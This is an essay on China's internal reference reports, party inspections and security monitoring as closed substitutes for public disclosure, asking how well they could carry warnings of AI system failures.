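# China's internal reports and other closed channels as substitutes for public disclosure, and whether they could carry warnings of AI failures

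## Why do rulers who censor the news need secret reports?

The Chinese Communist Party runs two news systems. Anyone can read the first, which includes newspapers such as the *People's Daily* and the public dispatches of Xinhua, the state news agency. The second, called *neibu* ("internal"), circulates only among officials of sufficient rank and includes news bulletins, research papers, yearbooks and documentary films. A *neican*, or internal reference report, is a classified report that journalists, scholars or think tanks write for these officials.

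China's internal reports and its public press carry very different news. The political scientist Martin Dimitrov, in *Eyes Only*, coded 3,612 issues of Xinhua's bulletin *Neibu cankao* ("Internal Reference") from 1949 to 1964. He found reports of famine, shortages, theft and corruption by officials, and unrest among ethnic and religious minorities, along with many accounts of what people were saying against the party. In the same years, the *People's Daily* concentrated on the party's achievements.

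The arrangement matters for any failure that officials would rather not publicise, because they could keep it out of the press and still report it to their superiors. The same applies to AI failures, meaning harm or malfunction caused by an AI system, including behaviour its operators did not intend and may not notice. How much protection this would give depends on what secret reporting can do.

### The dictator's dilemma

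Censorship is meant to keep news from citizens, but it also keeps news from the ruler, who reads the same newspapers. If editors may not print that the harvest has failed, the ruler will not learn of it from the press. The ruler can ask subordinates instead, but they have every reason to say that all is well, because the ruler can dismiss them. The more subordinates fear a ruler, the less they tell the ruler the truth, a problem known as the dictator's dilemma.

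The name comes from *The Dictator's Dilemma*, by the economist Ronald Wintrobe (1998), which illustrates the dilemma with the Roman emperor Nero. Nero was proudest of his lyre playing. Greek cities that held music contests began sending him all their prizes, and he concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen. An emperor who commands applause can't use it to judge how well he plays.

The Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu made a similar mistake, with worse consequences. In late 1989 he stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest to address a crowd that party officials had hastily assembled. Video shows his shock when the crowd jeered. He died four days later.

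*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) retells that episode but rejects part of the usual moral. Repression hides discontent from the ruler, but it also makes discontent easier to crush and leaves the opposition just as unsure how many people share its views. In the paper's model, a very repressive ruler sends out the security forces whether or not a threat exists, and survives. A moderately repressive ruler instead takes the risk of trusting professions of support, and sometimes loses power.

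So a ruler can use force in place of knowledge, though this has drawbacks, and it works only when the danger is a crowd. Sending out the police as a precaution does nothing about a virus or a badly designed reactor, so the ruler still has to know about failures of that sort.

Dimitrov goes further and holds that some regimes have solved the dilemma outright. In a 2023 interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, he pointed out that single-party communist regimes outlast every other type of dictatorship, and he credited institutions that collect news of discontent. Some of this information is voluntary, mainly complaints about housing, jobs or unpaid wages. The rest is involuntary, gathered through surveillance and informants. Dimitrov trusts the complaints more because someone asking for a flat has no reason to lie about needing one, whereas people who suspect surveillance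 may feign loyalty.

Dimitrov's best case is Bulgaria, where the government of the 1980s knew in detail how unpopular it was. It fell anyway, because the failing economy left it no money to buy support and people had lost much of their fear. Matovski (2024), in *Martin K. Dimitrov. Dictatorship and Information*, a review of Dimitrov's book, adds that the plotters who removed the Bulgarian leader Todor Zhivkov found the courage to do so after reading the security services' own reports on popular discontent.

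Bulgaria is good evidence that a feared government can know what its citizens think of it, which is the subject of most of this research. But that doesn't show that such a government would learn of a failed dam or vaccine. The officials and engineers in charge are often the only ones who know about such a failure, and they have reason to hide it.

### Why bad news stops on the way up

In China, officials may fear for their next posting rather than fear prison, because of how the party fills posts.

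The party had 100.3 million members in early 2026, about 7% of the population, according to the US Congressional Research Service (2026). A Central Committee of 205 sits above them. Twenty-three of its members form the Politburo, and seven of those form the Politburo Standing Committee, the country's top decision-making body, led by General Secretary Xi Jinping. Its members also hold the leading state posts. The second-ranked member, Li Qiang, is premier and runs the State Council, or cabinet. According to Lawrence's *China Primer*, the cabinet comprised 21 ministries, three commissions, the central bank and the National Audit Office at the start of 2025.

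Provincial and city governments do much of the daily work of governing. National leaders tend to rise through provincial and municipal posts, gathering patrons and allies on the way, according to the Asia Society's *Understanding the Black Box of Chinese Politics*. The party's personnel agency, the Organization Department, recruits and trains officials and assigns them to positions across party and state, according to an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's briefing (2024).

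A Chinese provincial leader depends on superiors for the job and for any promotion. Those superiors need to hear about an outbreak or an explosion in the province, but reporting it means telling them about trouble on the leader's own watch, and there are no voters to reward the honesty. Social scientists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a superior relies on a subordinate who has different interests and knows more about what is going on. *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang 2025) treats it as one of the party's two basic coordination problems, the other being agreement among the leaders themselves.

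### Eyes and ears, throat and tongue

Party leaders have long known that the normal chain of command filters what reaches them, and one of their remedies was to have journalists gather information for them as well as speak for the party. The full phrase describes the media as the party's "eyes, ears, throat and tongue", but English speakers usually hear only the "throat and tongue" half, translated as "mouthpiece".

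*Mouthpiece*, Haime's dictionary entry on the term, notes that Chinese scholars often trace it to an 1896 essay by the reformer Liang Qichao. Liang wanted newspapers to supervise the government and to speak to it as an equal. The party kept his terms but not the idea of equality. In its version, the throat and tongue carry the leaders' message to the public, while the eyes and ears gather information for the leaders. Lingua Sinica's *Journalists and Spies* dates the practice to the party's years at Yan'an, its base before and during the civil war, and notes that an investigation too sensitive to print can go up the hierarchy as a neican instead.

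The party's Central Committee set rules for the second job in July 1953. Schoenhals (1985) reproduces them in *Elite Information in China*, an early study of *Neibu cankao*. Xinhua reporters were to cover errors and difficulties in carrying out policy, the political mood of different social groups, natural disasters, and anything else unsuitable for open reporting. They were to report only facts, without their own views or any demand for action.

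In 1956 Liu Shaoqi, then one of the most senior leaders, told Xinhua's managers how to separate open reporting from internal reporting. If reporting an event openly would serve the enemy, reporters should write about it internally, even if it was true.

Xinhua's internal reports were useful to Beijing because the agency's reporters in the provinces answered to its head office in the capital, so they could write about local officials without depending on them for promotion. The 1953 rules still required reporters to work under the "supervision" of local party committees, which was a fairly large limit on their independence. Leaders valued the reports nonetheless. Dimitrov quotes Vice-Premier Chen Yi calling one of Xinhua's internal bulletins "our daily bread" in 1966.

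Censors also work on the internet, so the old division between internal reports and public news persists, even though an official with a phone can read complaints directly. Dimitrov cites a leaked 2011 directive on writing for party and government readers. It warns that casually releasing news of disasters, epidemics and unexpected incidents could disturb social stability. Public media need prior approval to report such events from the senior leader at the relevant level, who may have the most to lose from publication.

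China has three kinds of closed channel: internal reports, party inspections, and security and opinion monitoring. In a party inspection, a higher level of the party sends a team to examine a lower body and report back without going through that body's leaders. Security and opinion monitoring covers the work of police, informants and state security, and the systematic collection and scoring of press and online comment. All three give the central leadership some way to check what the chain of command reports.

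### Four jobs that news of a failure can do

A closed channel is any route by which information reaches rulers or officials while being withheld from the public. Public disclosure is the release of information so that anyone, including rivals, experts and victims, can read, check and act on it. It is tempting to compare the two by asking which gets the news to the top faster. That is only one of the things news of a failure is good for:

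- It can alert the top, where people have the money and authority to respond.
- It can warn others at risk, such as the neighbours of a leaking plant or the operators of another plant with the same valve.
- It can let outsiders check the claim, including experts who think the official account is wrong.
- It can help to hold someone responsible.

Closed channels exist to inform rulers, and a reporter who knows that the public will never see a text can be franker in it. Other people are warned only if a reader of the report decides to pass the warning on. Outsiders cannot check a document they are not allowed to see. Superiors can still punish a culprit, but they alone decide whether to do so, and the victims may never learn that anyone did wrong.

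The first weeks of the coronavirus epidemic in Wuhan show how much a reporter's public dispatches can differ from what the same reporter tells officials. The Xinhua reporter Liao Jun assured readers that the disease did not spread from person to person. According to Kang's *In Xi's China, even internal reports fall prey to censorship*, Liao also sent senior officials a confidential report that a mysterious and dangerous disease had appeared. The public reassurance left people in Wuhan worse off than silence would have.

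In July 2024, by contrast, the *Beijing News* publicly reported that tanker trucks were carrying liquid fuel made from coal and then cooking oil, without being cleaned in between. By the end of August the authorities had arrested two drivers and penalised three companies, and a national agency had drafted rules against the practice. Publishing the report warned people who bought cooking oil and put pressure on the firms named.

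The newspaper itself described the practice as an open secret in the trade. Dimitrov strongly suspects that internal reports had raised it months or even years earlier, and that officials placed the public story to look responsive. If so, leaders were alerted long before shoppers were. However, he has no internal document to prove this, and says it can't be checked until the relevant ones become available.

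### How outsiders know about a secret system

That gap is typical. When Schoenhals wrote in 1985, few if any foreigners had ever seen an issue of *Neibu cankao*. He relied on official collections of documents on journalism, a Beijing newspaperman, and friends of the children of people who received the bulletin. From these sources he guessed that it had 1,000 to 2,000 readers.

Researchers now have much more evidence. A library at the Chinese University of Hong Kong holds the complete run of the bulletin for 1949 to 1964, and the fall of communism in eastern Europe opened party and secret-police archives there. Dimitrov drew on both, along with nearly a hundred interviews in six countries. Papers written for insiders are the best evidence available because they weren't meant to impress the public. Leaders also sometimes wrote their reactions in the margins.

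Internal reports still contain only what somebody chose to write. In February 1959 Mao Zedong told provincial party secretaries that *Neibu cankao* had exaggerated the unrest at Beijing University two years earlier and had frightened him. An alarming report in the archive is therefore not proof that the event happened as described. Omissions are harder to detect than exaggerations, because a disaster that no one dared to report won't appear in the archive at all.

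The evidence from later decades is fragmentary. A 2014 leak from the propaganda department of Jiujiang, a prefecture in south-eastern China, included a weekly digest of opinion about the area. For one week in October, it recorded 159 items from print media, 908 from online media and 509 from discussion forums. The leak shows that the monitoring took place, but not whether anyone in Jiujiang acted differently as a result.

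Dimitrov calculates from Xinhua's yearbooks that central leaders wrote instructions on 1,460 of the agency's internal reports in 2005 and 4,557 in 2011. He takes the rise as a sign that leaders value the reports, which is a fair reading and counts against the idea that dictators ignore their intelligence. But Xinhua publishes these figures itself and has an interest in looking indispensable, and the totals don't show how many of the reports were warnings or how many of the instructions changed anything.

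Chinese academics told Dimitrov in interviews that an internal report can earn them a bigger bonus or a faster promotion than a journal article. This gives them a reason to write such reports, but also to write what their readers will like. The Associated Press, Kang's agency, spoke to a dozen academics, businesspeople and state journalists about the pressure not to question the party line even in confidential reports. It concluded that how this pressure affected policy was unclear because high-level politics is so secretive.

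Wang reports that foreigners can see less of China's archives under Xi than before, and that a 2021 data security law sharply restricts what people may send out of the country. He also says the system's classified tiers are poorly understood from open sources. In March 2023 an interviewer asked Dimitrov to explain the street protests that preceded the end of China's Covid restrictions a few months earlier. He replied that the archival evidence did not exist yet, and that he might be able to explain them in five, ten or fifteen years.

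## How does an internal reference report reach a leader?

On 30 January 1953, Xinhua's bulletin *Neibu cankao* carried an item from the agency's branch in Hebei, the province around Beijing, about serious lawbreaking by rural officials. Mao read it and wrote to Xinhua on 2 February that it was very useful. He told the agency to send it to party committees in the regions, provinces and cities, and to have its other branches collect similar stories. Zhang Chunlin's 2015 study of how the party uses internal reports to supervise its officials, *论中国共产党的内参舆论监督思想*, quotes the letter.

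Few internal reference reports reach a leader. Somebody has to write the report, an editor has to keep it out of the newspaper, and a bulletin that the leader reads has to include it.

### The writer and the editor

Most people who write internal reports also write for the public. In September 1953 Xinhua told its reporters that their main job was open reporting, but that their job also included writing up, for internal use, anything important they came across and could not publish. So an internal report often begins as unpublishable material from an ordinary assignment.

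Some newsrooms have teams dedicated to internal reference reports. In early 2018 two journalists from such a team at Hebei Television, the provincial broadcaster, went to Quzhou County to investigate reports of pollution. Attackers beat them badly, stole their equipment and threatened to throw them down a well, according to the China Media Project, a research group that follows the Chinese press. The firm under investigation called itself a goat-breeding cooperative but was making industrial plastic sprays. A commentary in the *Beijing News* defended the reporters by arguing that they were working undercover for the provincial party committee. Their findings were meant for provincial leaders rather than the public.

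At Xinhua and the other large news organisations, editors make the final decision whether to publish a story openly or circulate it internally, according to Dimitrov. Their party superiors may decide for them. A journalist at a big party-affiliated paper in Beijing told the China Media Project that his paper wrote internal briefs only occasionally, when editors or party officials decided that a critical story could not run.

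Editors have had some guidance on what to hold back. In January 1953 Xinhua passed on the view of Hu Qiaomu, who was in charge of news work nationally, that reporters should publish whatever they could, and explain why or ask head office when they couldn't. Guidance from 1987 covers crimes so vile that news of them might cause panic. A 1988 document adds matters that could damage China's image abroad, such as prostitution and drug trafficking. These are examples more than a general rule, so editors have a lot of discretion.

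Officials have at times taken secrecy to an extreme. From 1950 to 1956, Chinese newspapers printed no weather information because it was a state secret. Weather bureaus instead published internal magazines for officials, and the military weather bureau stamped the first issue of its magazine, *Tianqi* ("Weather"), top secret. Sinology Initiative's *毛沢東時代の内部雑誌について* (2023), an essay on the internal magazines of the Mao era, treats this as typical of a system in which secrecy was the rule.

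Not everything that censors remove from newspapers reaches an internal bulletin. Zhang distinguishes stories that are unsuitable for publication from stories that somebody has managed to block. Internal reporting exists for the unsuitable ones. Some blocked stories may also become internal reports, but Zhang thinks many are never reported at all.

Stories can also move from internal reports to the public news. Zhang quotes advice to journalists to file internally first when the facts are unclear, see what the authorities find, and publish when the moment is right. During the heyday of China's commercial press, from the mid-1990s to about 2008, enterprising reporters often used internal bulletins to find story leads. The formal route is more restrictive, because a 1998 notice requires anyone who wants to publish material from Xinhua's classified bulletins to ask the agency in writing to declassify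 it and wait for its consent.

### What the 1953 regulations ask for

The Central Committee's regulations of July 1953 were still the basic charter of *Neibu cankao* when Schoenhals studied it in 1985. They list six subjects for its reports: errors and difficulties in carrying out policy; the public mood; problems in "united front" work (the party's dealings with groups outside it); party methods still too experimental to publicise; natural disasters and the activities of counter-revolutionaries; and anything else unsuitable for open reporting.

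Xinhua decided that September that the first subject mattered most, so the charter gives priority to problems in carrying out the party's own policies. Technical accidents have no heading of their own, so a reporter who learned of a cracked dam could file it as an error in carrying out policy or under the catch-all heading at the end of the list.

The regulations also required reporters to leave out their own views and any demand for action, and to keep out of local disputes. Reporters had to say when a problem arose, what its current state was, where the information came from and how reliable it was. These rules are sensible when the reader can't check the facts. The leaked directive of 2011 still calls for clear and objective prose.

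One surviving report comes from Ningxia, in the north-west, where crowds were gathering in October 1979 to ask the gods for medicine. It gives the number of sites in one county and the size of the gatherings, from ten people to a thousand, and notes that 28 trucks brought in worshippers on the night of 17 October. The editors added that the area was short of doctors and clinics. A leader could infer that Ningxia needed clinics, although the part that Schoenhals translates contains no request.

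Reporters could send reports about lower-level party committees straight to Xinhua's head office. If a report concerned problems in a provincial or city committee, they first had to show it to the person in charge there, which gave senior officials more notice of criticism than lower-level ones got. The committee could object but couldn't block the report. If the reporter still wanted to send it, it went up with the committee's objections attached.

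The ban on asking for action has gradually lapsed. In *新闻内参创新发展路径探析*, Wang Pingyuan (2023), who works at the city broadcaster in Shaoxing, near Shanghai, describes a report its journalists wrote after a villager's tip in February 2021. Village officials had invented recipients for Covid subsidies. In the past, he explains, a reporter would have given only the facts, the evidence and the outcome. This report also made three sets of recommendations, and he considers such a "prescription" the real purpose of an internal report.

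A busy official will probably find a report easier to act on if it proposes a remedy. But if reporters come to feel that they need a remedy before they can file, the problems that nobody yet knows how to fix would be the slowest to reach leaders.

### The bulletins and their readers

Chinese internal publications have four grades of secrecy, from lowest to highest: *neibu* (for internal circulation), confidential, secret and top secret. Fewer people may read each higher grade. Top-secret material generally goes to Politburo members and provincial party secretaries.

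Xinhua sorts its own internal reports into four tiers by the rank of the reader:

| Tier | Bulletin | Readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplementary pages to *Guonei dongtai qingyang* ("Proofs on Domestic Developments") | The Politburo Standing Committee and a few other officials | The gravest and most urgent matters |
| 2 | *Guonei dongtai qingyang*, with *Cankao qingyang* ("Reference Proofs") for foreign news | Provincial and ministerial leaders and their deputies | Important developments, sensitive problems and major recommendations |
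| 3 | *Neibu cankao* | Officials at the level of prefectures and departments | Less sensitive reports |
| 4 | *Neican xuanbian* ("Selected Internal Reference"), a weekly | County officials and their military equivalents | The milder items from *Neibu cankao* and the domestic proofs |

*Neibu cankao*, which gave the system its name, is now in the third tier. Xinhua launched it on 22 September 1949, and at first only members of the Central Committee and the provincial standing committees could read it. The higher-ranking "proofs" seem to go back to February 1958, when the party's Secretariat, then under Deng Xiaoping, met to discuss the bulletin. The Secretariat decided that when valuable items were unsuitable even for *Neibu cankao*, Xinhua should print them as proof sheets and send them to the Politburo, the Secretariat and three departments that dealt with propaganda and foreign affairs.

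Ranking readers this way makes sense for alerting top leaders, since the worst news goes to the people with the most power. It works less well for warning others at risk. A county official responsible for a chemical plant might need to know why a similar plant exploded in another province, but the weekly for that rank carries only the milder items. For more serious news, the official depends on someone higher up to pass it down.

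Other organisations also run bulletins. The *People's Daily* gave up an early one because it largely duplicated Xinhua's. Unlike *Neibu cankao*, the paper's later *Qingkuang huibian* ("Situation Summary") included a good deal of its journalists' own opinion. The paper has also issued a digest of readers' letters. The *Guangming Daily*, the *China Youth Daily* and Shanghai's *Jiefang Daily* have had bulletins too. According to Zhang, only central media such as Xinhua, the *People's Daily* and China Central Television regularly send reports to the central leadership, while provincial and city media report to leaders at their own level. A report by the Shaoxing broadcaster therefore goes to Shaoxing's leaders, and must be passed up to reach anyone higher.

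Universities and think tanks joined the internal reference system later. Wang Shaoguang's *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases* identifies the first think tank as a group that began studying rural problems in 1980. Many of its members were children of officials, and the group's field reports went directly to central leaders. Ministries, state banks, the academies of science and social sciences and leading universities then set up research units. Many of these units print small runs of "briefings" and "references" as well as publishing openly.

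### What a leader's instruction sets in motion

A leader who receives an internal report can ignore it, read it and do nothing, or write a comment on it. The comment, called a *pishi*, is an instruction that requires officials to act on the report. Wang Shaoguang describes top leaders marking, annotating and forwarding such reports almost every day.

In *The CCP's Neican/Pishi Model*, the political scientist Wen-Hsuan Tsai (2015) treats the report and the instruction (*pishi*) as two parts of one way of making policy, and calls the pattern unique to China. In theory, the report tells superiors things that only their subordinates know. The instruction then gives that information official force. Dimitrov cites Tsai for the rule that a report that has received a *pishi* automatically has the status of a policy document inside the Chinese bureaucracy. Officials who could have ignored a journalist's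 account of a problem then have an order from above.

The outcome varies a great deal. In February 1984, 32 scientists wrote to the party leadership and the cabinet to propose a research station in Antarctica. Several leaders wrote comments on the letter. They weighed the scientists' request for 110 million yuan over ten years against more pressing needs and approved a smaller budget. The station opened a year after the letter.

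Wang Pingyuan, who works for the city broadcaster in Shaoxing, describes a case from 2020 in which residents called the broadcaster's hotline to complain about a programme to renovate old housing estates. Workmen had torn out window bars and injured people, and residents were getting angrier. The reporters judged the subject too inflammatory to broadcast and sent the city's leaders an internal report. By his account, the leaders wrote instructions at once, and city departments carried out a joint inspection and fixed the problems. He gives no figures for how many estates improved.

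In July 2022 a gale in the same city blew down a pane of glass, which killed a street trader. Videos of the accident were online before the local media had confirmed the facts. The broadcaster's reporters traced the glass to a rooftop awning, found that such structures were common and had caused other accidents, and again chose to write an internal report. The city then began a campaign to deal with them. The campaign may well have removed dangerous awnings faster than a news item would have, but in the meantime the reporters had told officials about the danger without warning the people who walked under the awnings.

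Leaders have also used the bulletins to communicate with one another. In December 1959 *Neibu cankao* printed a report on pig breeding at a commune in Hebei, along with a letter from Mao recommending the report and urging party leaders at every level to consider raising pigs on a large scale. Printing the letter there spared him from issuing a formal Central Committee circular. The case also shows that a leader's instruction can spread an enthusiasm as well as correct a mistake.

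### What the counts can and cannot show

The best data on this come from Dimitrov, who coded 3,612 issues of *Neibu cankao* spanning fifteen years. Over that long a period, a few brave reporters or a brief political thaw can't account for the bad news in the bulletin. A researcher would need an independent record of the country's disasters to learn what share of them the bulletin reported, or how quickly.

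He counted 1,460 Xinhua reports on which central leaders wrote instructions in 2005 (four a day) and 4,557 in 2011 (about twelve a day). If anything, these figures understate how much leaders read, since a leader can read a report closely without writing on it.

Nobody can work out a report's chance of getting a response without knowing how many reports Xinhua sent up each year. If the agency tripled its output between 2005 and 2011, that chance hardly changed. A leader's comment in the margin also doesn't show that a report is accurate, because the leader usually knows about the event only from the report. Mao, for example, paid attention to accounts of student unrest in 1957 that he later called exaggerated.

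The count of annotated reports leaves out missed warnings, whether a leader passed over them or an editor dropped them. If leaders annotated thousands of useful reports in a year but overlooked one about a failing reactor, the year would still look excellent by that count.

### The letter of March 1986

The best-known case in technology began with four senior scientists: the optics researcher Wang Daheng, the nuclear physicist Wang Ganchang, the radio engineer Chen Fangyun and the space-control specialist Yang Jiachi. The United States had announced its "Star Wars" missile defence plan, western Europe had launched the Eureka research programme, and Japan had a ten-year science policy. The four believed that China was about to fall behind permanently.

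Wang Daheng drafted a letter, and they revised it for more than a month, according to *863计划* (Liu Zhaohui, 2019), a magazine history of the program that followed. They argued that China could not buy real high technology from abroad and had to develop its own. They also said it should use the experts it already had and start at once, because it might not be able to catch up if it started late.

The letter is dated 3 March 1986. Wang Daheng's assistant, Zhang Hong, was the son-in-law of Deng Xiaoping, then China's paramount leader, and passed it on to him. *王大珩*, a profile of Wang Daheng (Yin Chuanhong, 2023), calls this route the "back door". Two days later Deng wrote on the letter that the proposal was very important and needed a quick decision.

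The decision was made less quickly than the instruction. Du Xiangwan, who later served as chief scientist of the resulting programme's laser group, recalls in *“两弹一星”和工程科技的创新发展* (2019) that the State Council brought in more than 200 scientists, who spent over half a year on the proposal. They settled on limited goals and a combination of military and civilian work, with priority for civilian work. After three rounds of assessment, the leadership issued the plan on 18 November 1986. It covered seven fields, including biotechnology, space, information technology and energy, and was named the 863 Program after the year and month of the letter.

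When officials asked Wang Ganchang during the assessment how much money the work would need, he hesitated for a long time and then suggested 200 million yuan a year. According to Liu's article in Xinmin Weekly (2019), the leadership granted 10 billion, in a year when the whole state budget was around 200 billion. Over the roughly fifteen years the planners had in mind, that would be more than three times the yearly sum he had suggested. The programme ran until 2016.

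*National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, an official summary from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, credits Deng's "strategic vision and resolution". In *Futurists of Beijing*, Gewirtz argues that this familiar story leaves out Zhao Ziyang, then premier. Zhao and a network of officials around him had already been promoting policies to meet what they called a "New Technological Revolution", which Gewirtz regards as crucial background to the programme. If he is right, the letter reached a leadership that was already partly receptive, and the two-day response is less remarkable than it looks.

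The case is still good evidence that a technical argument from outside the chain of command can reach the top of the Chinese system and get a serious hearing. It is weaker evidence about warnings of failure. The four scientists wanted China to build something, and the leadership could agree without any official admitting a mistake. The 200 experts did give the proposal a real check, but the government chose them. The letter got through so fast because one of the scientists had Deng's son-in-law as an assistant, and an equally able scientist without such an assistant would have needed another route.

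Wang Shaoguang includes the letter among six cases in which internal reports shaped policy, although he describes private letters sent through personal connections as a separate, unconventional route. The other five are the Antarctic station, a bankruptcy law, price reform, the opening of the coast to trade, and the economist Hu Angang's advice. None concerns an accident or an epidemic, and because he chose all six for their influence, they can't show how often such reports fail.

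### Why people write them

Dimitrov found in interviews that academics write internal reports partly for bonuses and promotion. Journalists have also had a professional reason to write them. Editors have tended to give internal assignments to their most senior or capable reporters, who could write more fully and with less polemic than in a newspaper, though censorship under Xi has reduced that freedom. The Shaoxing reports on housing renovation and Covid subsidies both won provincial awards for internal reporting, and the broadcaster's procedure for such reports runs from choosing the topic to rewarding the author.

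The larger reward for writing an internal report is access to leaders. In 1987 Wang Jian, a researcher at the state planning commission's economic institute, sent leaders a paper through Xinhua that proposed drawing China's coastal regions into world trade. Deng backed the idea in January 1988, the Politburo adopted it as a strategy in February, and Wang Jian was one of the country's ten "outstanding youths" that year. In 1993 Xinhua internally published a study by Hu Angang and Wang Shaoguang of the Chinese state's capacity to govern. Wang Shaoguang reports that six of their seven recommendations became policy. The leadership later invited Hu to its policy consultations.

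Local newsrooms get fewer of these rewards. Wang Pingyuan complains that internal reporting is short of staff and initiative and lacks proper systems for evaluating the work, and that reports take a long time to edit and deliver. Newsrooms are also getting fewer tips, because people with a grievance can now go straight to a government website or the mayor's hotline.

Members of the elite have also at times used *Neibu cankao* to lobby for their own policies. Schoenhals points out that whoever controls the contents of a bulletin has considerable power if the whole Politburo reads it every day. In 1962 *Neibu cankao* ran a series of favourable reports on experiments that gave farming households more responsibility for their own output. Mao opposed the experiments, and on the limited evidence available, Schoenhals thinks he feared that the reports would win over his colleagues, who depended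 on the bulletin for their knowledge of the countryside. Mao reprimanded Xinhua and forbade it to publish any more such reports.

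## What do party inspectors and the security services add?

Leaders who learn about the countryside from one bulletin depend on whoever writes it, which seems to have worried Mao in 1962. Today's leaders have several other sources. Party inspectors go into ministries, provinces and state companies to question staff and read files. Police and state security watch people directly, and analysts summarise what the public says online. If these sources were independent, an official hiding a failure would have to keep it out of all of them.

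### How a party inspection works

The party's regulations on inspections (*xunshi*), which the Politburo last revised in early 2024, require the Central Committee and the provincial committees to inspect every organisation they manage within each five-year term. Central teams cover provincial leaderships, central ministries, and the banks, companies and universities that the centre manages directly. Cities and counties run a similar system for the organisations below them, down to the villages.

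A leading group directs the central inspection teams. Its head is the secretary of the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the party's anti-corruption agency, and one of the deputies is normally the head of the Organization Department, which assigns officials to their posts. So the first people to hear a team's findings can investigate the officials responsible or move them.

The latest round of inspections began in October 2026, when 15 teams went into the Ministry of Education and 31 universities for about two months. China Central Television reported that the teams had set up phone lines and postboxes and would take tips until 21 December. The teams want tips about the leaders of each institution and the heads of the party bodies directly below it, mainly about breaches of party discipline.

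Before it arrives, a team collects briefings on those leaders from other offices, including the ones that handle discipline, personnel, propaganda, policing, audits, statistics and citizens' petitions. Once there, it can interview leaders and staff one at a time, copy files and minutes, sit in on meetings, hand out questionnaires and visit lower-level units. It can also check what officials have declared about their personal affairs. Reporters get far less access. The team is not allowed to run disciplinary investigations, so it passes leads about individuals to the discipline bodies.

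The team then writes a report, and can add a separate one on any problem that seems widespread or built into the system. The team must discuss its main findings with the head of the inspected body and listen to the reply, much as Xinhua reporters in 1953 had to show their criticisms to the provincial leader concerned. The report goes to the leading group and then to the party leadership at that level. Central inspections are reported to China's top leaders, and Xi chaired the Politburo meeting that reviewed the results of one round in March 2024, according to Xinhua's *CPC leadership reviews disciplinary inspection report* (2024).

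Officials can lose their posts or go on trial for hiding information from an inspection team, retaliating against people who talked to it, or faking the corrections it asked for. Inspectors can be punished for missing an important problem that they should have found. It is hard to know how often the party enforces this rule, but it gives inspectors a reason to search carefully. It probably gives them less reason to look for technical faults, because an inspector without technical training can fairly say that a software flaw was not something they should have found.

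### What the public learns

The regulations call for publishing news of a team's arrival, its feedback and the corrections "in an appropriate manner", which leaves a lot of discretion. The round before the current one covered 36 central bodies and started on 8 April 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's anti-graft chief stresses high-quality disciplinary inspection for sound five-year plan launch* (2026). On 25 October Xinhua announced that the teams had given their feedback. Its notice mentions a meeting that reviewed the problems they had found, but doesn't name any of them. It adds that leads about some officials had gone to the discipline commission and the Organization Department.

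A fuller account of an inspection may follow, but it can take more than a year. Inspectors spent from April to July 2024 at the National Bureau of Statistics and gave their feedback that October. The bureau's newspaper, China Information News (2025), printed an account of the corrections in September 2025, 17 months after the team arrived. The account opens with the meetings that the bureau's leaders held to study Xi's speeches. In the meantime, anyone relying on the bureau's figures had no way of knowing what the inspectors thought of those figures.

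China's central environmental inspections are more open. The inspection teams look for pollution and damage to nature, and the environment ministry publishes selected cases during the visits. New regulations in May 2025 gave the system a higher legal status and set out its procedures, according to China Policy's *new round of central environmental inspections under upgraded rules* (2025). In May 2026 the ministry sent out another batch of teams for a month. Hou (2026) reported in *China launches new round of central environmental inspections* that they covered seven provincial-level regions, from Guangdong in the south to Xinjiang in the north-west.

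A published case warns people who live near the plant and shows operators of similar plants what inspectors will punish. The ministry chooses the cases, so a plant missing from the list may still be polluting. Still, the practice suggests that Chinese inspectors can do their job without secrecy. Pollution is probably easier to publicise because residents can often see or smell it, and because the blame tends to fall on a firm or a local government. Party inspections deal with the conduct of senior officials, which the party prefers to judge in private.

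### What inspectors are looking for

The regulations define inspection as political supervision whose basic task is to uphold Xi's position and the authority of the central leadership. Inspection teams check whether a body has carried out party policy and Xi's instructions, whether its leaders are corrupt, how it appoints people, and whether it has fixed the problems that earlier inspections and audits found. *Revised rules to 'sharpen sword' in graft fight* (Cui, 2024) reports that the 2024 revision put more weight on supervising party chiefs.

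Technical safety isn't on this list. A team could still examine it when checking whether a ministry had carried out a safety policy, or if the leaders who sent the team had told it to look.

Party inspections do uncover corruption. Asia Society's *China 5* cites reports that more than 60% of major corruption cases start with tips from the public during inspections. It also credits an earlier round of inspections in Xinjiang and other regions with helping to bring down Ma Xingrui, a member of the Politburo. Few local subordinates would have dared to accuse someone of that rank through the normal chain of command.

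Discipline bodies across the country received 968,000 letters and other reports in the first quarter of 2026, including 264,000 accusations, according to Sun Shaolong (2026), in *一季度全国纪检监察机关处分18.3万人 包括56名省部级干部*. They opened 245,000 cases and punished 183,000 people, 56 of them of provincial or ministerial rank. Officials evidently have not managed to block all bad news from this channel, though these figures don't show how much corruption goes undetected.

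Central inspection teams have also visited the bodies that oversee technology. Xinhua's *Disciplinary inspectors enter central Party, state institutions for inspection* (2020) lists the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Emergency Management among the targets of a round that year. In 2023 inspectors returned to the industry ministry and visited the science ministry, the agency for defence science and 26 state-owned companies. Cai reports in *China's graft-busters to 'delve deep' in new round of corruption inspections* that they were looking for "potential major risks". Another team spent a month at the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, and according to OODA Loop the visit ended in "stern criticism".

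Party inspectors reach the regulators that would have to deal with a failing AI system, and at least one round of inspections was told to look for risks before they turned into disasters. The teams now in the universities have a similar instruction. But "risk" is a broad word in Chinese politics, and Li Xi, the head of the discipline commission, spoke in 2023 of security risks. Inspectors could follow their instructions and still spend the whole visit on leaks, debts and foreign influence rather than AI failures.

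Central inspections can also come too late. Inspectors visited the industry ministry in 2020 and again in 2023, so a fault that appeared in between would have had to wait for the second visit unless it came out some other way. The ministry also inspects the units below it, and China Electronics News (2026) reported the launch of the sixth round of these inspections in April. Under the regulations, however, a ministry's own party secretary is generally in charge of its inspections, so a team that found a serious problem in a ministry laboratory would be reporting to someone who might share the blame. The regulations do not list private companies as targets of inspection.

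When inspectors do find a general problem, they can send a written proposal to the government departments responsible, asking for closer supervision or better rules. A warning about faulty equipment in one hospital could then reach the regulator responsible for all hospitals. This is a useful route for warnings within the state, provided someone on the inspection team recognises that other hospitals might have the same fault.

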